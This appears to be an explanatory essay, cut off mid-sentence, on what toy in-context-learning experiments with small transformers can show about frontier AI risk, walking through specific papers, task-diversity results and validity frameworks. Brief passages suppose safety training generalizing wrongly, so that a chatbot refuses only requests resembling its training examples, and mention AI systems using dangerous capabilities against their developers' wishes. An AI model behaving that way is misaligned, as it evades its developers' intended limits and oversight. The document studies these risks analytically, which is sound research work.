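# What toy-task generalization experiments can and cannot tell us about frontier AI risk

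## Toy experiments and the claims built on them

In a toy-task generalization experiment, researchers train a small neural network on an artificial problem and then measure how well it handles cases that its training did not include. The problem is called a toy because the experimenter specifies all of it. In a typical one, the network has to work out an unknown linear function from a few dozen of its values. These experiments are basic research in machine learning, usually meant to find out how networks learn. People also cite the results in arguments about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and about how likely those models are to cause serious harm.

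A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, called parameters or weights. To train one, researchers feed it an example, compare its output with the right answer, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many thousands or millions of times. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, which for text are tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, the last of which outputs a prediction of the next item. In each layer, a step called attention mixes into each position a weighted average of the information at earlier positions, and the content determines how much each position counts. A prediction at the end of a long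 prompt can therefore draw on a detail near its start.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict its data, which for a chatbot is mostly text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers of current models add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says this last stage teaches the company's models to solve science problems, write code and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Most of what people call safety training happens after pretraining.

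In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat* and then gives *chien*, which a large language model continues with *dog*. It is unclear from such a case whether the model has learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one that it met many times in pretraining, so they built an artificial version.

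The remaining term is "out-of-distribution", which describes test cases that the process generating the training data would never, or almost never, produce. Suppose researchers train a network only on functions of the form f(x) = ax, with the slope a drawn at random between 1 and 5. A prompt might give the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and ask for the value at 4, which is 12. A slope of 3.17 may never have come up in training, but the random draw could easily have produced it, so a test on that slope is new without being out-of-distribution. A slope of 40 is out-of-distribution. So is a prompt that gives the pairs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) and asks for the value at 4, which is 16, because no function of the form ax fits those pairs. A network can do very well on new slopes between 1 and 5 and badly on the other two tests, so its results could be used to support a headline that it "generalizes"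 or one that it "fails to generalize".

### The function-class setup

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with the first formal treatment of in-context learning in transformers, and researchers still use their setup. The setup starts from a function class, a family of functions that share one form. The basic experiment uses linear functions of 20 inputs.

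1. Draw a random function. A linear function of 20 inputs has 20 coefficients, written together as w, and its value is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$. The program draws each coefficient from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw random inputs in the same way, each a list of 20 numbers, and compute the function's value at each.
3. Show the network the pairs (x, f(x)) one after another, and at every new x ask for the value before revealing it. The coefficients themselves never appear in the prompt.
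4. Score each answer by its squared error, adjust the network's weights to lower the average, and start again with a new function.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(M_\theta(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\bigr)^2\right]$$

where $P^i$ is the prompt up to the point where it contains i complete pairs and one further input $x_{i+1}$, $M_\theta(P^i)$ is the network's answer, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over random prompts. If the true value is 12 and the network outputs 11, the squared error is 1.

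Garg and colleagues used a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, built on the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They started from random weights and trained it for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, for a total of 32 million random functions. The training data contained no text. Papers in this line of work often call this process "pretraining", which readers who know the word from chatbots can easily take to mean more than it does here.

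They then froze the weights and tested the network on new random functions. The natural comparison is least squares, the textbook method that picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, 20 examples determine the function, so least squares makes no error with 20 or more. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, too few for any method to recover the function fully, it also performed about as well as least squares. The usual summary, that the transformer "matches least squares", is fair, though a small gap remains.

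A second network trained on sparse functions, in which only 3 of the 20 coefficients differ from zero. Here least squares is no longer the best method, because it ignores the sparsity. The Lasso, a variant that adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, does better. The transformer scored 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, against 0.62 and 0.08 for the Lasso. The Lasso reaches its answer by repeated approximation, while the transformer gets there in one pass through its layers. On small decision trees, where the function's value depends on a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, a third transformer beat the standard methods they tried by a wide margin: 0.12 after 100 examples, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. (XGBoost improved to 0.31 when they gave it only the signs of the inputs, which are all that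 matters to these trees.)

Garg and colleagues checked whether the network had simply stored the functions it was trained on. If it had kept all 32 million sets of coefficients and picked the best match for each test, its error would have been about 0.2, hundreds of times what they measured. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct functions. Picking the best match among those would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network still came close to the original result. So it had acquired some procedure for working out a linear function from examples. These results don't establish whether that procedure is least squares, but tests on out-of-distribution prompts offer some evidence.

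The results of those tests were mixed. When all the example inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs and the final input had another, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. Tripling the coefficients raised it to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. Least squares would have made no error in any of these cases because scale doesn't affect its accuracy, so the network agrees with least squares near the training data but diverges from it further out. Garg and colleagues called the model "quite robust" to such shifts. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a 2026 paper on specialised models, is more pessimistic about networks trained this way. It cites later experiments in which they failed once the prompts shifted, in a pattern that suggested they were memorizing the training distribution more than executing an algorithm. Both descriptions can be true of the same kind of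 network because robustness depends on the type and size of the shift.

Garg and colleagues were careful about what their results mean for real language models. They wrote that the implications need "further investigation" and left open how far large language models learn from their prompts in a comparable way.

### Why researchers use toy tasks

The main advantage of toy experiments is that the training data are fully known. Nobody can list everything in a commercial chatbot's training text, so when the chatbot solves a puzzle, it is hard to rule out that the text included that puzzle or a similar one. The memorization check above was possible only because the experimenters had generated every function themselves. Knowing how the data were generated also makes "out-of-distribution" a factual matter, because anyone can verify from the formula that the experimenters' random draw would practically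 never produce an input three times the usual length.

The runs also take little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per item in the data. For the network of Garg and colleagues, that gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which a single modern graphics processor can perform in hours. A university group can afford to train dozens of such networks.

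Because toy models take little compute to train, researchers can retrain them many times, changing one factor at a time. No one can afford to retrain a frontier model ten times to measure the effect of a single factor. Garg and colleagues varied the number of distinct training functions and kept the rest of the training setup the same. In other runs, they varied the size of the network from 0.2 million to 9.5 million parameters and found that larger networks did better, often much better on the harder out-of-distribution prompts.

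Linear functions also help theorists, who can often work out the best possible answer mathematically and sometimes what training will converge to. *Context Collapse* (2026) chooses linear regression for this reason, as a "controlled and analytically tractable setting". But linear functions are very different from language. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) defends simple, solvable models as a source of insight into transformers, and in the same discussion leaves the effect of natural language to future work.

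### How large the gap is

That distance is harder to quantify than it used to be. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now come without parameter counts or dataset sizes. The firm numbers are for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights.

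Three Chinese models show the scale of frontier models. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) disclose both the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Moonshot, which publishes its models under the brand Kimi, announced the larger Kimi K3 in July 2026 without saying how much data it was trained on (Kimi, 2026). The model card, *Kimi K3*, adds how much of the network is active at once. This matters because all three are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token.

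| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-function transformer (2022) | 9.5 million | 9.5 million | 32 million random prompts, no text |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | no figure in the announcement |

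DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 170,000 times as many parameters as the toy transformer, or 5,000 times as many counting only those active for a given token. For Kimi K3, the ratios are about 295,000 and 11,000. A full toy prompt has about 80 items, counting inputs and outputs separately, so the toy transformer's 32 million training prompts contain about 2.6 billion items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, nearly 13,000 times as many. By the same rule of thumb as before, its training took on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, tens of millions of times as many as the toy run. These figures probably understate the capability gap between the toy transformer and the frontier, since DeepSeek put its own model three to six months behind the leading ones in reasoning, and Kimi conceded that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

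The training data differ in kind as well as in quantity. The toy network's billions of items all come from one short procedure, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro's trillions of tokens of text contain an enormous variety of tasks that nobody designed. Unlike the toy network, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both networks use the transformer architecture, which DeepSeek modified, and both were trained to predict the next item. Any argument from one to the other has to rest on these shared features.

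### Two opposite uses

People who doubt that dangerous AI is near can argue that a system capable of serious harm on its own would have to cope with situations unlike its training data, and that small transformers fail in such situations. For example, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) reports that a transformer made erratic predictions on sums of two function types it had learned separately. Since frontier models are transformers too, these skeptics conclude that frontier models also remix what they have seen, and that the danger is far off.

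People who worry that safety training will fail in new situations start from a different observation: a network can learn a rule that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Suppose every training input lies between 0 and 1 and the right output is the input itself. The rules "return x" and "return x, but never more than 1" fit those data equally well, but for an input of 5, the first gives 5 and the second gives 1. Similarly, a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests might learn to refuse only those that resemble the training examples. It would still behave perfectly on tests similar to the training data.

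The doubters' argument requires a network that becomes incompetent outside its training data, while the worriers' argument requires one that stays competent there but does the wrong thing. Squared error, the usual score in function-class experiments, does not distinguish the two cases. A network that outputs 1 where the right answer is 5 has a squared error of 16, whether it has consistently applied the capped rule or produced an arbitrary number. Researchers can tell which happened only by examining the predictions themselves and exactly what the network had seen before it made them.

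## Reconstructing an experiment from its paper

An abstract rarely gives enough detail about a network's training data and test cases, so a reader has to look for it in the rest of the paper. The 2023 paper by Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind is a good one to practise on because it drew headlines about the limits of AI, it is short, and its appendix describes most of the design in two pages.

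The same three researchers also presented the work at a workshop as *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (2023). The abstract differs a little but the conclusion is the same, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.

### What the researchers trained

Yadlowsky and colleagues reused Garg and colleagues' transformer design, which has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it for a million steps with 1,024 sequences per step, or about a billion sequences in total, 32 times as many as Garg and colleagues used. The sequences contained no text, and the researchers did not start from an existing language model.

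In the appendix they describe the network as "of GPT-2 scale". The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, 13 times as many as the toy network. Both have 12 layers, but the toy network's are much narrower. Researchers in this field often use "GPT-2" to name a design of any size, so the parameter count is the figure to write down. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the name for a network with 6 layers and half the width of this one.

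The functions came from four classes:

- Dense linear functions of 20 inputs, in which every coefficient counts.
- Sparse linear functions of 20 inputs, in which only 2 coefficients differ from zero.
- ReLU networks. Here the function that the transformer has to predict is itself a small neural network, with random weights, 20 inputs and 100 hidden units.
- Sinusoids, or waves, of a single input: f(x) = β cos(2πωx). The height β comes from a normal distribution. The frequency ω, which is the number of full cycles per unit of x, comes from a gamma distribution, which yields only positive numbers and here has an average of 1.

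Each training run used one of the four classes or a mixture of two, such as half dense and half sparse. For each prompt in a mixture, the program picked one of the two classes at random and drew a single function from it, which produced all the examples in the prompt. A network given lines and waves therefore trained on a billion prompts that each came from either a line or a wave, never from a sum of the two.

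### Choosing between familiar classes

A network trained on a mixture of function classes has to infer from the examples which class of function the prompt uses. The dense-and-sparse network did this well. With 16 examples in the prompt, it was about as accurate on each class as a network trained only on that class. The gap was also small at other prompt lengths, and it shrank as the number of examples grew. The single-class networks did badly on each other's functions, so one general method for linear functions could not have explained the result. Results were similar for a mixture of dense linear functions and ReLU networks.

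Yadlowsky and colleagues infer that this selection is near-optimal from two results. Garg and colleagues had shown that single-class networks come close to the best standard methods for linear functions, and the mixed network comes close to the single-class networks.

They also compared networks of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters and found that larger ones were generally better at selection, though not in every case. After training on the dense-and-sparse mixture, the smallest network did relatively poorly on dense functions, while the other two were about equal. On sparse functions, both smaller networks did much worse than the largest. After training on dense functions and ReLU networks, size made no difference on ReLU prompts. The researchers report size comparisons only for function classes in the training data, so their paper has no evidence on whether its well-known failures on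 other functions shrink or grow in larger networks.

Some functions, such as those with about 4 nonzero coefficients, fall between the two linear classes. On these, the mixed network was as accurate as the specialists, but its predictions lay between theirs. Perhaps the network could combine what it had learned about two classes. The researchers tested that idea on lines and waves, which have much less in common.

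### A line plus a wave

Take the line 2x and the wave cos(2πx), and give each a weight of one half. Their weighted sum is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi x) = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\pi x)$$

which gives f(0) = 0.5, f(0.5) = 0 and f(1) = 1.5. No training function fits these values. Every line in the training data passes through zero at x = 0, where this function equals 0.5. Every training wave is at its full height at x = 0, so a wave that starts at 0.5 can never reach 1.5.

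The prompt still holds enough information to solve the problem. Someone who guessed the right form, a slope times x plus a height times a cosine, could find the three unknown numbers from a handful of exact values. At x = 1.5 the right answer is 1. A network that fell back on the line y = x would answer 1.5, and one that fell back on the wave alone, −0.5.

When Yadlowsky and colleagues gave such sums to the network that had trained on lines and waves, its predictions depended on how heavily the line and the wave were each weighted. If one dominated, the predictions were reasonable, because a function from the dominant class was nearly right. If both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and followed neither the true function nor any pattern that the examples supported. A network that had trained only on lines behaved more predictably, and its predictions roughly followed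 the best straight line through the examples.

Wang, Wang and colleagues later measured this kind of fallback in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024). They trained separate networks on linear functions, quadratic functions and small ReLU networks, then tested each on the classes it had not seen. With enough examples in the prompt, each network was about as accurate as a model from its own training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent (the usual step-by-step training method). So a network can fail in an orderly way, by applying a familiar kind of function where it doesn't belong. The erratic predictions came from a network trained on two classes and tested on a function that was close to neither.

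The evidence for the erratic predictions consists of plots. The researchers fixed a set of examples, varied the final input along the x-axis and drew the network's answers as a curve. The plots clearly show that the failure happens, but the paper gives no average error over many such sums, so a reader can't tell how large the failure typically is.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with extreme frequencies. According to its formula, the gamma distribution produces a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 about 23 times in a billion draws, and nearly all of these are above 5. The paper's figure of approximately 100 in a billion is an upper bound. The network coped well with uncommon frequencies but broke down when they became so extreme that they had hardly ever appeared in training.

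"Uncommon" also needs a number. A frequency above 3 comes up only once in about 3,000 draws, but a network that trains on a billion waves still gets more than 300,000 prompts with such a frequency. Success on one is weak evidence that the network can go beyond its training data.

### What the authors claimed

In "the regimes studied", the paper reports strong evidence that the networks select among the classes they were trained on, and "limited evidence" that they generalize beyond their training data. This is a weaker claim than that transformers can't generalize. The paper also suggests, tentatively, that the in-context learning of large models "may be more closely tied" to what the training data cover than to any built-in tendency to generalize.

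To make the toy network more like a language model, which works with a fixed list of tokens, the researchers also sorted its numerical inputs and outputs into bins and treated each bin as a token. This version's error hardly fell during training, and they left the problem to future work. They also left open how the results carry over to language, noting that it is unclear what a function class, a training mixture or a weighted sum would correspond to in ordinary text. They did not study how the network arrives at its predictions.

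### How the answer depends on training variety

If coverage of the training data is what matters, the same network design should pass or fail depending on how varied its training was. Several groups have tested this, but they define variety, or "task diversity", differently. In these papers, a task is usually one function.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured task diversity by the number of distinct tasks. They drew a fixed set of linear functions of 8 inputs from a normal distribution, trained a network on that set alone, and tested it on new functions from the same distribution. They used fresh inputs every time and added random noise to the functions' values.

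The experiment compared the network with two ideal methods. The first averages the functions in the training set, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. This is the best possible method for the training data, where the answer is always one of those functions. The second is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and it is the best method for functions drawn from the whole normal distribution.

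With up to about 64 training functions, the network behaved like the first method and did badly on new functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, the effect of extra training reversed. Below that threshold, more data on the same functions pulled the network towards the stored set. Above it, more data on the same functions made the network better at new ones, although this meant a higher error on the training functions than it could have achieved. The threshold depends on the setup:

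- A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions.
- The threshold roughly doubled with each doubling of the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 and then to 32.
- Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, lowered it.

By this measure, the networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues saw as much variety as possible, since the program drew a new function for every prompt. Their failures must have another cause. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that adding more training functions from the old class did not improve results on new classes.

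In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead varied how different the training tasks were from one another. Each task was a linear function of 10 inputs, whose 10 coefficients can be pictured as an arrow in 10-dimensional space. They gave all the arrows the same length, so that the tips lie on a sphere, and trained each network only on functions whose arrows were within a certain angle of one fixed direction. The training functions are all much alike when that angle is 15 degrees, and their arrows cover the whole sphere when it is 180 degrees.

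Below about 120 degrees, the networks were accurate on functions inside the training region and got worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they were accurate everywhere, even on arrows that pointed almost directly away from the centre of the region. Noise in the values moved the transition to about 135 degrees. The transition happened at about the same angle in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and in networks trained on functions with fewer inputs.

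The untrained part of the sphere is easy to overestimate from the angle alone. In 10 dimensions, a training region that reaches 120 degrees from its centre covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to extend their method to the remaining 6%. In 3 dimensions, where the transition also came near 120 degrees, the region covers 75%. The networks still generalized, because the best method for the training region would have failed outside it.

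Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the angle and the number of tasks together. With too few tasks, a network learned only those tasks. With many tasks from a narrow region, it generalized within that region, and with many tasks from a wide region, it generalized everywhere. Similar transitions appeared when they replaced the linear functions with a yes-or-no classification task or with small ReLU networks. They don't think their result contradicts the 2023 paper. In each of their experiments, the test functions had the same form as the training functions, whereas the 2023 network was tested on a line plus a wave, which belongs to neither of the classes it had trained on.

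More varied training can also improve accuracy on weighted sums. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on five separate waves: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. For a second network, they replaced sin 3x with weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x and kept the amount of training the same. They then tested both on sums of the first four waves, most of which neither network had seen. After more than 30 examples, the average squared error was 0.049 for the first network and 0.0015 for the second, compared with 0.156 for random guesses. Training on one kind of sum had cut the error on the others to about a thirtieth. The improvement was not uniform, because the first network was already accurate on sums of sin x and cos x.

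Kwon and colleagues obtained a result that is hard to square with this. They trained a network on three separate cosine waves, never on sums, and it predicted weighted sums of the three well. Their explanation is that a network can generalize to anything in the "span" of its training tasks, meaning every function that one can build by adding them up with some weights. For a simplified transformer with a single layer and very long prompts, they prove that the average squared error is

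$$q\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

where σ² is the noise, q is the number of independent directions that the training tasks cover and θ is the angle between the test tasks and the span. Inside the span θ is zero, and only the noise remains.

The first network of Zhang and colleagues was tested on sums inside its span and failed on most of them. The two studies differ in the waves, the range of inputs and the prompt length (40 examples versus 150), and neither isolates the cause. The rule also doesn't explain the 120 degrees. Arrows within 15 degrees of one direction already span the whole space, yet the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on them did not generalize to all of it. So a test task may need to lie in the span, but that isn't sufficient. It is safest to say only that one network failed on a line plus a wave after one kind of training.

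Two other papers from 2026 show that the amount of data matters along with its variety. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and a varying number of rare ones, which shared the other 10%. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks switched from recognising known tasks to learning new ones from the prompt. But more rare tasks also meant less data for each. When the researchers held the data per rare task fixed, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Wider networks and longer training delayed the switch but did not remove it.

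Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when generalization of this kind appears and when it goes away again. Their training data are artificial documents. Each has one of D topics, and a topic is a list of probabilities for K words. A network can store the topics, or it can estimate word frequencies from the document in front of it, which also works for topics it has never met. If the topics are numerous enough, the network learns the second method first. With N documents of T words each, a learner that makes the best use of the data and stores the topics has an excess error of about

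$$\frac{DK}{2NT}$$

so storing becomes accurate once the number of training words, NT, is well above DK. With 512 topics and 32 words, DK is 16,384, or just 128 documents of 128 words. Transformers with one layer followed the prediction closely. As the training data grew past this point, they got better on known topics and worse on new ones.

The authors conclude that the network will inevitably lose its ability to generalize as the data grow, unless something constrains its parameters or cuts training short. Raventós and colleagues saw no such loss above their threshold, even when they quadrupled the training data, and suspected that some implicit constraint was preventing it. Researchers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same network, depending on when they stopped training it.

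### What to extract from any such paper

Most of these facts are in the methods section or the appendix. It helps to write them down before reading the authors' discussion.

1. The parameter count, the number of layers, and whether training began from random weights or from an existing model. A label such as "GPT-2" settles none of this.
2. The formula for the training functions and inputs, with the ranges, the noise and the total number of sequences.
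3. The variety of the training tasks: how many distinct ones there were, how much they differed, how much data each received, and whether any single prompt combined several of them.
4. One concrete test case with numbers. Check by hand whether the training program could have produced it and, if so, roughly how often.
5. Whether the prompt contained enough information for a correct answer. If no method could have succeeded, the failure reveals nothing about the network.
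6. The comparison that gives the error a scale, such as the best possible method at one end and random guesses at the other.
7. The form of the evidence. An average over thousands of prompts and several networks supports a general statement, while a plot of one prompt shows only that something can happen.
8. What the wrong answers looked like, and in particular whether they followed a consistent rule.
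9. Which results the researchers repeated with other network sizes or training lengths. A trend in one result doesn't automatically apply to the others.
10. The authors' main claim in their own words, with every "may" and "in the regimes studied" left in, and the questions they list as open.
11. Other versions of the paper, and later experiments that changed one part of the design.

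## Writing down the inference from small model to frontier system

A toy experiment's results describe one small network. They are evidence about frontier models only under further assumptions, which people who cite these experiments often leave out. For example, someone might argue, "A transformer failed on a line plus a wave, so transformers can't cope with anything new, so dangerous AI is a long way off." Only the first clause comes from an experiment. Each of the two inferences that follow depends on several unstated premises, which nobody can judge until someone writes them down.

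*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that suits writing down this inference. Researchers who make such claims at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would have to attach a "claim inventory" that lists each claim, how far it is meant to apply, what a reader would need to check it, and what makes it uncertain, such as differences between the test and real use. The proposal is mainly for assurances that a model is safe enough, but the same list works for claims that models are dangerous.

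They also separate descriptive claims, such as a score on a test, from normative ones, such as "this model is safe enough". A toy experiment yields only descriptive claims, so an argument from a toy experiment to a verdict on safety must include a premise about how much risk is acceptable.

### Five kinds of conclusion

How much evidence a conclusion needs depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a toy experiment can do |
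|---|---|---|
| It can happen | Some transformer is accurate on functions outside its training region | Establish it with one clear example |
| It cannot happen | No transformer is ever accurate outside its training region | Refute it with one clear example |
| A given cause produces it | Widening the training region makes a transformer accurate outside it | Establish it for the networks tested |
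| It happens this often | A chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation out of 1,000 | Measure a rate on the experimenter's own test cases |
| It changes with scale | The failure becomes rarer as models grow | Show a trend across the sizes tested |

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer that could work out new linear functions from its prompt. That one network was enough to show that a transformer can learn to do this, and to refute the claim that none can. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, apply this logic to choosing a model for a study. They accept even a commercial chatbot with secret weights for an existence proof. For claims about how a model generally behaves, they say researchers should know exactly which version they tested.

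A counterexample can also defeat an argument that sounds conclusive. In the experiments of Goddard and colleagues, networks trained on a wide region of functions also predicted functions outside it well. Once the region reached about 45 degrees from its centre, networks could also handle functions whose coefficient arrows were shorter than any in training. One could have argued that the networks were bound to fail outside the region, because training pushes a network towards the best method for its training data, and that method gives zero probability to every function outside the region. The argument fails because the networks that succeeded had not settled on that ideal method.

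A failure in one setup can't establish an impossibility in the same way. It shows that one network, after one kind of training, got certain prompts wrong, whereas "transformers cannot do this" is a claim about every size, dataset and prompt. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network failed on a line plus a wave. Zhang and colleagues found similar failures with other waves, including in a version of Meta's language model Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on such functions. Yet one change to the training data removed most of the error in their small network, and Kwon and colleagues' network predicted sums of waves after training only on separate ones. So transformers can sometimes combine functions they have learned separately.

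Repeated failures in varied setups make a general limit more likely, but to establish one, researchers need a proof that covers every case. For example, no method can fully recover a random linear function with 20 unknown coefficients from 10 examples, because infinitely many functions fit those examples equally well.

What a toy success shows also depends on which models a claim covers. It refutes the claim that no transformer can do the task, but it doesn't refute the claim that no model trained on text can. It shows that some transformer can do the task, not that a frontier model can.

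A toy network can provide a counterexample even though it has little in common with a frontier model. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) explain why in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, drawing on the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff's work on minimal models, which make no attempt to resemble the real system. His example is Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters moved around a grid according to a mild preference, such as wanting a third of their neighbours to be of their own kind. The grid still became segregated, which undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation because it shows how segregation could arise. A how-actually explanation would show how segregation does arise in real cities, which Schelling's model left open.

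Suzuki and Sugawara also require that people who know the field find the model's scenario coherent and plausible. Many toy experiments on unwanted behaviour are open to challenge on this point. If a network misbehaves only because its training rewarded exactly that misbehaviour, the result does not refute the belief that ordinary training is safe.

A causal claim needs a comparison in which only one factor changes. Goddard and colleagues varied the width of the training region and got consistent results when they repeated runs with new starting weights and newly drawn functions. They can therefore say that the wider region caused the broader generalization in their networks. A frontier model might still generalize well for some other reason, since different causes can produce the same behaviour.

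A failure rate depends on which cases the researchers count and what they count as a failure. After training on separate waves, the first network of Zhang and colleagues had average errors between 0.0017 and 0.18 on seven kinds of sum. It failed on all seven if the cutoff for failure is an error of 0.001, on four if it is 0.01, and on two if it is 0.05. These numbers don't measure how often a deployed model fails, which also depends on what its users ask.

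Rates measured on commercial models can also go out of date quickly. Michaelov and colleagues cite a prime-number recognition test on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Frequency is still central to risk, since a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about a thousand times in a billion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "how often and why" AI systems use dangerous capabilities against their developers' preferences as part of assessing loss of control. Toy experiments can help explain why a model might do this, but not how often a real one would.

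A conclusion about scale requires results at several sizes. The largest network that Yadlowsky and colleagues compared was about 48 times the size of the smallest, and the gap between the largest and a frontier model is far greater. A trend across these networks might continue to frontier scale, but results from the small networks alone can't confirm that.

### The toy effect and the frontier effect

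König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a precise way to state what has to transfer from one model to another. They treat research on foundation models (large models that serve as a basis for many uses) as a search for causes. A training recipe, written ψ, is everything about training that developers can control, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. A treatment a is a change to the recipe, and an outcome y is any property of the resulting model that someone cares about. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

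$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and the expectation averages over random variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment fits this form. The recipe is training on separate waves, the treatment replaces one wave with weighted sums, and the outcome is the average squared error on sums after more than 30 examples. The estimated effect is 0.0015 − 0.0494, or about −0.048.

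"The network failed on a line plus a wave" describes the outcome of a single recipe with nothing to compare it to, so it is not an effect. Yadlowsky and colleagues' broader suggestion that in-context learning depends on what the training data cover is about an effect, since it implies that different data would have led to a different result. When someone cites a toy failure as a result of some feature of transformers, it is worth asking what the failing network was compared with.

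König and colleagues adapt four types of validity from the social sciences. Each corresponds to a way a conclusion about an effect can be wrong.

- Statistical validity is about whether the estimate is reliable. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 test samples, which reduces the noise from individual prompts. Such an average doesn't reveal how much the result would change if someone repeated the training from new random weights.
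- Internal validity is about whether the treatment really caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of training and the number of function types the same for both networks, which rules out two other explanations. Comparisons between published models are much weaker in this respect. Newer models have newer architectures but also newer training data, so their better scores don't prove that the architecture helped.
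- External validity is about whether the same effect would occur under the recipe of interest, for instance in a much larger model.
- Construct validity is about whether the treatment and the outcome are the ones that the research question asks about. Privacy researchers, for example, want to know how much private data a model would leak after pretraining, in which it typically sees each document once. To save money, they often fine-tune a finished model on the data several times instead. Repetition increases memorization, so this method tends to overestimate the leakage.

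External validity and construct validity are easy to confuse. According to König and colleagues, external validity is in doubt when researchers ask the same causal question about a different recipe, and construct validity is in doubt when a substitute treatment or outcome may have changed the question.

Their framework also covers proxy models, which developers train by the same recipe as a large model but with far less computation. A proxy keeps the original treatment and outcome, so the main threat is to external validity. König and colleagues stress that researchers have to test larger models to learn whether a proxy result holds at a larger scale. Predictions from proxies to larger models have a mixed record.

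A network trained on random functions is further from the frontier than a proxy model, because much more than its size is different:

| | Frontier model | Proxy model | Function-class model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over a trillion parameters, where known | Usually much smaller | 9.5 million parameters |
| Training data | Mostly text | The same mixture, usually less of it | Values of random functions |
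| Treatment (example) | More varied tasks in the text | The same | More kinds of function |
| Outcome (example) | Success on unfamiliar tasks | The same | Squared error |

Let a, y and ψ stand for the treatment, outcome and recipe at the frontier, and a′, y′ and ψ′ for their counterparts in the toy experiment. The gap between the two effects is

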